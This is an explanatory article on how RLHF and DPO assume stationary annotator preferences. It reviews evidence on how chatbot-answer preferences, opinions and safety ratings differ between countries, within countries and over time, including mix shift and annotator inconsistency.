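# How reliable RLHF and direct preference optimisation are when annotators' preferences differ by region and change over time

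## What do RLHF and DPO assume about the people who label the data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge but no tendency to be useful. In RLHF, annotators then read two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones chosen. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a later and simpler method that uses the same labels for the same purpose. Developers ask for comparisons because, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

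One of the best documented cases is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. To label the data, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that this group did not represent everyone who would use the model, and that the model was fitted to the preferences of a particular set of people. The equations behind RLHF and DPO contain no term for who the labellers are.

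### RLHF step by step

The process usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which annotators write good answers to prompts and developers train the language model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, the usual name for the language model in training. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, and later steps keep the policy close to this copy.

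To collect comparisons, the developers next sample two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and an annotator picks one, though some projects use more than two answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, annotators picked the best of four. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so we can seldom tell from the data whether a second person would have chosen differently.

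The developers then fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. To connect scores with choices they need a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r^*$ is an unknown "true" reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The left-hand side is the preference distribution: for each prompt and pair of answers, the probability that a person drawn from a given population prefers the first. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward changes nothing. The developers choose the reward model $r_\phi$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

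$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If 70% of annotators choose the first answer of a pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

The standard check on a reward model is reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained on the labels from four and tested on those from the fifth. Reward accuracy was 72.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. The small drop is good evidence that a reward model generalises to new annotators from the same hiring pool, but weak evidence about people elsewhere, since OpenAI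 recruited all five groups through the same two firms and screened them partly on their agreement with its own researchers.

Disagreement among annotators limits reward accuracy. The InstructGPT annotators agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If their labels are independent draws from one population, even a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single annotator's label only 73% to 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. A score of 72% should therefore be judged against that range rather than against 100%.

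In the last step the developers train the policy to produce answers that score well:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the policy and the reference policy give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy shifts towards answers that were rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those the annotators compared, and because a policy trained without it can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers. Developers usually solve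 this optimisation problem with a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation.

These steps can repeat in a cycle, which Ouyang and colleagues describe: annotators compare answers from the current best policy, and the developers train a new reward model and then a new policy. According to Lambert, commercial vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, a typical contract might run for six weeks, and Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Such a preference dataset builds up over weeks or months, and the annotators may change during that time.

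### DPO from the same objective

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is costly and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both. They start from the objective above, which has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

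Lambert goes through the proof line by line in *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his textbook. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and the right-hand side of this formula, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the right-hand side is the best policy.

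The formula also shows how strongly the policy depends on $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and one answer's reward is higher by 1, which corresponds to 73% of annotators preferring it, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of that answer over the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Between the two answers, the policy therefore gives the majority's choice almost every time, rather than 73% of the time, unless the reference policy very strongly favoured the other answer.

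Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term in $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the policy, the reference policy and the labels. For a single comparison it is

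$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Averaged over the dataset, this is the reward-model loss with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the rejected answer higher.

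Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the substitution loses no generality. Any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has a corresponding policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In the ideal case, RLHF and DPO therefore reach the same policy from the same labels, and switching between them does not change whose preferences the policy reflects. In practice, DPO works from a fixed set of answers, while RLHF samples new ones throughout training. RLHF also produces a separate reward model that testers can try on preference pairs from a new country, whereas with DPO they have to compute the scores from the policy and its reference model.

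### Preference labels in current training

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) still calls RLHF the dominant way to fit language models to human preferences, but it also describes other methods that developers use alongside it. In AI feedback, a language model judges answers in place of an annotator, often against a written list of principles called a constitution. A rubric scores an answer on separate criteria $c_k$ and combines the scores in a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$, where $w_k$ is the weight of each criterion. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer without an annotator.

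Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, though the print edition of his book, from Manning, describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists user feedback, synthetic data and preference data for reinforcement learning, but gives no figure for the human share. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers provide. DPO is still used in openly documented models such as Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, although Lambert thinks it leads to a solid model but not the best one. He adds that most DPO training today uses labels from a strong language model.

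These changes reduce the problem of regional preferences but don't remove it. A program can check a proof, whose correctness doesn't depend on the country, but it can't check whether advice about a family quarrel is too blunt. When a language model labels such answers, its labels reflect its earlier training, some of it on human preferences, and the principles or rubric that somebody wrote for it.

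### Where stationarity enters

The true reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, $r^*(x,y)$, depends on a prompt and an answer. It has no index for the person judging, the place where they live or the date. Rafailov and colleagues treat the training data as a static dataset sampled from the single distribution $p^*$ that this reward defines. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the full assumption out. With $\mu$ for the distribution of prompts and $\pi^{o}$ for the model that produced the answers, the probability of a training example in which the annotator chose $y_1$ is

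$$\mu(x)\;\pi^{o}(y_1\mid x)\;\pi^{o}(y_2\mid x)\;p^*(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)$$

and every example is an independent draw from this one distribution. Stationarity is the assumption that the preference distribution $p^*$ is the same for all the training data and when people use the model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, identify it as a key assumption of current preference training, and one that changes in the surveyed population can break as well as changes of mind.

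The assumption allows people to disagree. A probability of 70% may mean that seven people in ten always prefer the first answer, that everyone prefers it seven times in ten, or that 90% of people prefer it in one country and 50% in another, with equal numbers of labels from each. The best-fitting gap is 0.85 in all three cases, because the training examples don't record who chose. Son and colleagues observe that standard methods treat a real change in preferences as noise in the labels.

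Stationarity is also a separate assumption from the Bradley-Terry model, which limits the preferences it can represent by giving each answer a single score. Even if each region followed the model exactly, with its own rewards, the distribution of the combined labels would still change if the regions' shares of the data changed.

Rubrics can rest on the same assumption. Shan and Shao allow a rubric to depend on the prompt, the subject area and the language. But language is a poor substitute for region, because the same request in Spanish would get the same rubric whether it came from Mexico City or Madrid.

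### Preference drift, mix shift and prompt shift

Suppose labels arrive in rounds. Let $p_{c,t}$ be the probability that a person in region $c$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ in round $t$, let $w_{c,t}$ be that region's share of the annotators, and let $\mu_t$ be the distribution of prompts. If annotators from every region see the same prompts, the probability behind the labels in round $t$ is

$$\bar{p}_t = \sum_c w_{c,t}\, p_{c,t}$$

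The later round, $t'$, can also stand for the period when people use the model, in which case $w_{c,t'}$ is each region's share of users. Three things can then change.

Preference drift is a change in what the same population prefers:

$$p_{c,t} \neq p_{c,t'} \ \text{ for some region } c$$

New medical findings, for example, might lead people in one country to want more cautious health advice than they wanted a year before.

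Mix shift is a change in the regions' shares, with each region's own preferences unchanged:

$$w_{c,t} \neq w_{c,t'} \ \text{ for some } c, \ \text{ while } \ p_{c,t} = p_{c,t'} \ \text{ for every } c$$

Prompt shift is a change in what people ask, or in which language, with preferences between given answers unchanged:

$$\mu_t(x) \neq \mu_{t'}(x), \ \text{ while } \ p_{c,t} = p_{c,t'} \ \text{ for every } c$$

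Prompt shift can make reward models less accurate because they are reliable mainly on prompts like those in their training data. A dataset that is 96% English holds little evidence about other languages. Ouyang and colleagues mention that their annotators sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak.

The answers also change between rounds, because each round samples them from a newer model. Developers deal with this by collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers. These comparisons also come from a new group of annotators, whose preferences may differ from the previous group's.

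The three shifts often happen together. When a product becomes popular in a new country, its new users have different preferences and ask different questions. Much of the technical literature does not separate the shifts. Son and colleagues replace $r(x,y)$ with a reward that also depends on time, which covers both preference drift and mix shift, and they hold the prompts fixed. Xu and colleagues group geography, demography, language and social trends under a single heading. Combining the shifts is reasonable for showing that a method is fragile, but it makes it harder to choose a fix. After preference drift, old labels no longer match current preferences, whereas after mix shift they still describe the people who gave them and only their weight in the total is wrong.

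Preferences can differ between countries without changing over time. Suppose 70% of people in country A and 40% in country B prefer the more direct of two answers, and these figures stay constant. If each country supplies half the annotators in every round, the labels favour the direct answer 55% of the time in each round, so the training data are stationary. The resulting model may suit one country better than the other, but discounting old labels would not correct this.

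This fixed difference can produce non-stationarity in two ways. First, the mix of annotators can change. If country A supplies 80% of the annotators in the first round and 20% in the second, support for the direct answer falls from 64% to 46%, and the majority reverses although no one has changed their mind. Second, users may live in different places from the annotators. If each country supplies half the annotators throughout training but all the users are in country B, the model learns from a 55% majority for the direct answer and then serves people of whom 60% prefer the other one.

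The second situation can easily arise, as it did in the InstructGPT project. OpenAI hired contractors through two firms, while its customers came from a waiting list that it had seeded with its own employees. It is harder for outsiders to establish how often the annotator pool moves between countries, and Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the whole process. A developer could move the pool unintentionally by changing vendors, as could a vendor by opening a new office.

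With two countries, the size of the error is the change in the label probability, which equals the change in country A's share multiplied by the gap in preferences, $(w_{A,t} - w_{A,t'})(p_A - p_B)$. In the example of the moving pool, this is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percentage points. If the two countries' preferences had differed by only 2 points, the same change in recruitment would have changed the label probability by 1.2 points.

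## How far do preferences differ between countries, and how far within them?

To measure how far preferences differ between countries, researchers need people in several countries to judge the same answers to the same requests, but they have seldom collected such data. Much of the evidence instead comes from opinion surveys or from ratings of whether a text is safe or offensive. Opinions on a survey question can differ by 40 percentage points between two countries, but choices between everyday chatbot answers look much the same in Brazil as in France on the values that researchers have tested.

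### Choices between chatbot answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Meta, compared such choices directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each participant saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from a set of 60 that covered ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?". Participants read the prompts and answers in their own language, though half of those in India preferred English to Hindi.

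For every prompt, participants chose among four short answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. One was the model's default answer. To get the others, the researchers prompted the model to answer from different value perspectives, then picked one answer from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. For 70% of the prompts they used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of beliefs in many countries:

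- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put less weight on these and go with more acceptance of social change and individual choice.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values stress the environment, tolerance of foreigners and minorities, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

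These two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variance between countries in the World Values Survey, according to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026). If national values also shape which chatbot answers people prefer, preferences should differ between countries when the answers differ along these dimensions.

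Zhang and colleagues found very similar distributions of preferences in all five countries. They scored each choice as 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores, leaving out the prompts on which the person chose the default answer. In every country the scores centred near 0.5, and a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The researchers suggest that the countries looked alike because the prompts were about everyday topics. Inglehart and Welzel built their dimensions on questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, which have little to do with travel recommendations or productivity tips.

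The survey's design favoured variation between individuals. In an earlier study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues had looked for the values on which individuals differed most, and they chose the survey's two dimensions partly on that basis. Careless answers would also produce some spread. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on these dimensions, or seven on each if the prompts divide evenly. Someone who picked at random among the three written answers to seven prompts would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of how widely individuals differ than of how close the five national averages are, since each average is based on 3,000 people. However, careless choices would also shrink any gap between the averages.

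Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more oriented to self-expression, than the balanced answer that participants had seen. It was right 80% to 91% of the time on the hand-picked answers, whose values the researchers already knew. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two dimensions. Of the people, 41% scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model for each. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models tended to give.

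The 41% figure is more reliable evidence of which way the models lean than of how far they lean. A model's answer received the full score of 1 if GPT-4o rated it even slightly more secular-rational than the balanced answer, whereas a participant scored 1 only by choosing the answer at the far end of the dimension. The researchers also did not ask the other 59% whether they disliked the models' answers.

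The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to write an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, and about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. Indian participants' scores were distributed much like everyone else's, so the survey found no difference between people that matches this shift in the models. Because the models' answers are similar, annotators also have a limited choice, which led Zhang and colleagues to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment, with more varied answers.

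PRISM covers many more countries, but with far fewer people in each. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a crowdwork platform. They aimed for roughly census-matched samples of about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, and spread the rest across other regions as evenly as they could. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They opened each conversation with a prompt about anything they liked, something that reflected their values, or something controversial in their community. Up to four models then answered in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

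Where participants came from affected what they asked about. Participants from every other region raised abortion less often than Americans did. Across all topics, 11% of the tested links between participants' identity and their choice of topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This is evidence that changing the mix of regions also shifts the distribution of prompts.

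The evidence on preferences is weaker. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others, then repeated the ranking with participants from one region at a time. PaLM 2 fell 4 places among Americans, Llama 7B fell 7 places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose 7 places among those from Africa. But PRISM has only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people gave very noisy rankings, with no clear winner among the top ten models. Some of the regional changes may therefore be due to chance. Others may reflect the different questions people asked, because the researchers balanced the types of conversation but not their topics.

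PRISM gives clearer evidence of differences between individuals. In 40 cases at least two people happened to rate the same answer to the same prompt, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. In 44 cases a single person rated identical answers, and the scores differed by only 6 points. The sample is small, many of the exchanges were greetings, and some of the 35 points may come from people using the slider differently. Still, eight people gave scores from 21 to 100 to the same reply to "hello", which has no obvious cultural content. Within the American sample, participants would choose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when shown it beside three others.

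### Opinions in cross-national surveys

Opinion surveys show much larger differences between countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, turned two of them into a test for language models called GlobalOpinionQA. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question $q$, the researchers compare the probabilities $P_m$ that a model gives to the options with the shares $P_c$ of people in country $c$ who chose them. The similarity between model and country is the average over all $n$ questions:

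$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Big[1 - \mathrm{JSD}\big(P_m(\cdot\mid q),\,P_c(\cdot\mid q)\big)\Big]$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum when the two have no option in common.

Durmus and colleagues tested an Anthropic model trained with human feedback mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even when the questions were in Russian, its answers resembled American opinion more than Russian opinion.

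When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, 41% of respondents in the United States chose the economy, compared with 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia. The model gave that option a probability of about 1%. Suppose American and Russian annotators also differed by 42 points in how often they preferred one answer to another. If the American share of annotators fell from 80% to 20%, with Russians making up the rest, the label probability would change by 0.6 × 42, or about 25 points.

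But people's opinions on a subject may not predict which answers they prefer. Someone who thinks the economy matters more than democracy might still want a chatbot to present both sides, and someone who values democracy more might reject an answer that agrees with them because it lectures. Durmus and colleagues caution that the surveys were not meant for evaluating language models. Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that opinions and choices can differ, since value dimensions that separate countries well in the World Values Survey did not separate them when people chose between answers. However, their prompts left out most of the subjects on which national opinion differs, so people's choices might still vary as widely as their opinions if they asked a chatbot about democracy.

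Language models can exaggerate differences between countries. In surveys, about 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked a language model how someone from Russia would answer, it gave that option a probability of 74%. Anyone who used the model in place of Russian annotators on this question would have recorded a large national difference where the surveys found none.

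### Judgements of safety and offence

Safety ratings are closer to preference labels than opinions are, because raters judge a particular text. Several research groups have asked people in more than one country to rate the same material. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a set of chatbot conversations, each with many safety ratings and details of the raters. One part has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot, with ratings from 173 people in the United States and India, according to *SimBench* (2025). For *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, rated how offensive they found social media comments.

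Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed both, along with PRISM and five other datasets. A search had given them 1,062 candidate records, and only these eight datasets recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. The researchers assigned each rater to a cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and fitted a model of the ratings:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \boldsymbol{\beta}_C^{\top}\mathbf{C}_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

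Here $H_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s rating of item $j$, $\mathbf{C}_i$ indicates the rater's zone, $u_i$ is the rater's general strictness, $v_j$ is the item's general severity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. If zones matter, adding them to the model should reduce the differences in strictness between raters.

They shrank by about 5% on average. The figure was 7.6% for DICES, 5.2% for D3CODE and 1.4% for PRISM. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity together accounted for about the same amount. The largest figure, 18.4%, came from a dataset of AI-generated images in which raters from each culture judged a separate set of images, so differences between the images may have contributed to it.

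These percentages measure only how strict raters are overall. Suppose Indian raters object to jokes about religion, American raters object to jokes about race, and both groups mark the same number of conversations as unsafe. The zones would explain none of the variance in strictness, even though the two groups would disagree about many conversations. This kind of disagreement matters for preference training because annotators compare one answer with another.

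A second analysis by Saakyan and colleagues is therefore more relevant. They grouped raters by which of the four combinations of Inglehart-Welzel values their country had, then looked for items that most people in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this test. One was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from countries with traditional and self-expression values found it offensive, but none of the eight from countries with secular and self-expression values did.

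Some of these items may have been counted by chance. The researchers accepted groups with as few as three ratings and counted an item when the estimated probability of a split exceeded 50%. Under their formula, if two of three raters in one group call an item unsafe and none of three in the other do, the probability is 64% and the item counts. With a threshold of 70%, the overall rate fell to about 3%. The 13% rate in DICES is harder to attribute to small groups, because each conversation had dozens of ratings from only two countries. Of the 130 conversations counted there, 107 were ones that probably only the Indian raters would have called unsafe.

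In newer safety benchmarks, annotators from the same country agreed much more on some tasks than on others. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers from each country rated each item's sensitivity in that country from 1 to 5. Their agreement averaged 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), three annotators from the same place judged whether an answer was safe and whether it suited the local culture. On a similar measure, agreement was highest in Bangladesh and Singapore, at above 0.9 in both.

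### How much of the variance lies between countries?

A single number could in principle express how much countries matter: the share of the total variance in people's choices that lies between countries rather than within them. Suppose country A supplies a share $w$ of the annotators and country B the rest, and let $\bar p$ be the overall probability of choosing the first answer. The share is

$$\frac{w(1-w)\,(p_A-p_B)^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

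In the earlier example, 70% of people in country A and 40% in country B prefer the more direct answer, and each country supplies half the annotators. The variance between countries is 0.0225 and the total variance is 0.2475, so only 9% of the variance lies between the countries, even though their majorities prefer opposite answers. When each country supplies half the annotators and the overall split is 50/50, this share equals the square of the difference between the two countries' proportions. A gap of 10 percentage points then corresponds to 1% of the variance, and a gap of 22 points to 5%.

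No published estimate measures exactly this quantity. The 5% from Saakyan and colleagues is a share of the variance in raters' strictness, which excludes differences between items and leftover noise, so it does not translate into a gap of 22 points.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) obtained larger figures in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They took answers to questions about values and opinions from 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, and put the same questions to 10 language models. They then calculated how close each respondent's answers were to each model's, averaged over the questions. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variance in these scores, depending on the model, and between 15% and 22% for most models. A set of 15 personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, explained a similar amount or less.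 Country and all 15 characteristics together left more than half of the variance unexplained for every model.

These shares are probably higher than they would be for a single choice. Averaging over dozens of questions cancels out many of the quirks in a person's answers, so country accounts for more of the variation that remains. The scores also measure distance from a model, so two people can have the same score while disagreeing with the model about different things.

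How much country explains also depends on the questions. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 21 questions about abstract values, in which respondents say how much they resemble a person described in a sentence or two. Country explained much less for most models. They suggest that the original, wider set of questions may capture a country's political climate and media as well as its residents' values.

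Country appears to matter more in another analysis of the World Values Survey. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares pairs of groups that differ in only one characteristic, for instance women of the same age, education and income in two countries. Changing the country altered the distribution of answers more than changing the gender in roughly 92% of comparisons, and more than changing the education level in about 82%. (These percentages are converted from the paper's Cliff's delta values, 0.846 and 0.649, assuming no ties.) But the analysis doesn't measure how much people within each group disagree, so country could be the best single predictor of an individual's answers and still predict them badly.

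### Is country the right unit?

This distinction helps with an older dispute among researchers who study values, which Wightman and colleagues summarise. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units, with a stronger effect than demographic differences inside them. Both claims can be true, because if country accounts for 15% of the variance and each personal characteristic for less, most of the variation is within countries but country is still the most informative grouping.

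Country is a sensible grouping for developers studying mix shift, because firms recruit annotators by country. Mix shift can do harm even when only a small share of the variance lies between countries, such as the 9% in the example.

Country is a worse guide to what an individual user wants. Suppose the two countries in the example have equal numbers of users. A single model that gives everyone the direct answer disappoints 30% of users in country A and 60% in country B, or 45% overall. With a separate model for each country, the overall figure falls to 35%. The remaining 35% is due to disagreement within each country, which country-level models cannot remove.

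Country still matters when annotators are recruited to demographic quotas. Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample so that all countries had roughly the same mix of personal characteristics. If differences in this mix had caused the national differences, the country averages should have moved closer together, but they barely did. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Similarly, Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural zone improved the prediction of safety ratings in six of eight datasets, even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

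Grouping countries together is convenient when samples are small, but it can hide important differences. One of the Inglehart-Welzel zones, for example, contains both Guatemala and the Philippines. Smaller groupings can matter too. In the European data, the agreement scores of Protestants and Muslims differed by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria, the two countries furthest apart. Wightman and colleagues also found that country and personal characteristics together predicted agreement much better than either did alone, so a developer who records only an annotator's country misses useful information.

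## Is a regional difference in labels a difference in preferences?

If 70% of annotators in one country and 40% in another choose the more direct of two answers, the obvious conclusion is that people in the second country like directness less. But a label only records which answer an annotator picked, and preference is not the only thing that affects the choice. There are six main explanations for such a gap:

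- Some annotators have no settled opinion and pick an answer because the task requires one.
- Annotators in the two countries understand the question differently.
- They use rating scales differently.
- The translation makes one of the answers sound ruder or stiffer than the original.
- Annotators in one country are tired or distressed by their work.
- People in the two countries really do want different answers.

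Comparisons between countries in other fields face the same problem. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) warns that its country rankings may mix real differences with effects of translation, interpretation and answering style. This is a question of validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. If a gap between countries comes from a bad translation, a developer should fix the translation rather than train a separate model for the country.

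### Answers without a settled opinion

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace this finding to a 1964 study by Converse, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

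The simplest test is to ask the same person twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons between chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but the sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance.

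Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two larger datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026). In *PluriHarms*, annotators in the United States rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers read each case and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. These proportions depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. The cases also don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected only large differences. Kirk and colleagues found an average difference of only 6 points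 between scores for identical answers.

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, the same annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

To see whether inconsistency affects the combined labels, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator $a$ and harm theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm:

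$$\text{ratio}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\mathrm{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

The ratio is the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme, divided by the average variance of random, equal-sized sets of the same annotator's ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The second figure is misleading because, in the detailed results, 13.19 points is the difference in mean ratings between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

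The 18.6% is also hard to verify. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from all of them, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They do not explain how they got 18.6% from these counts.

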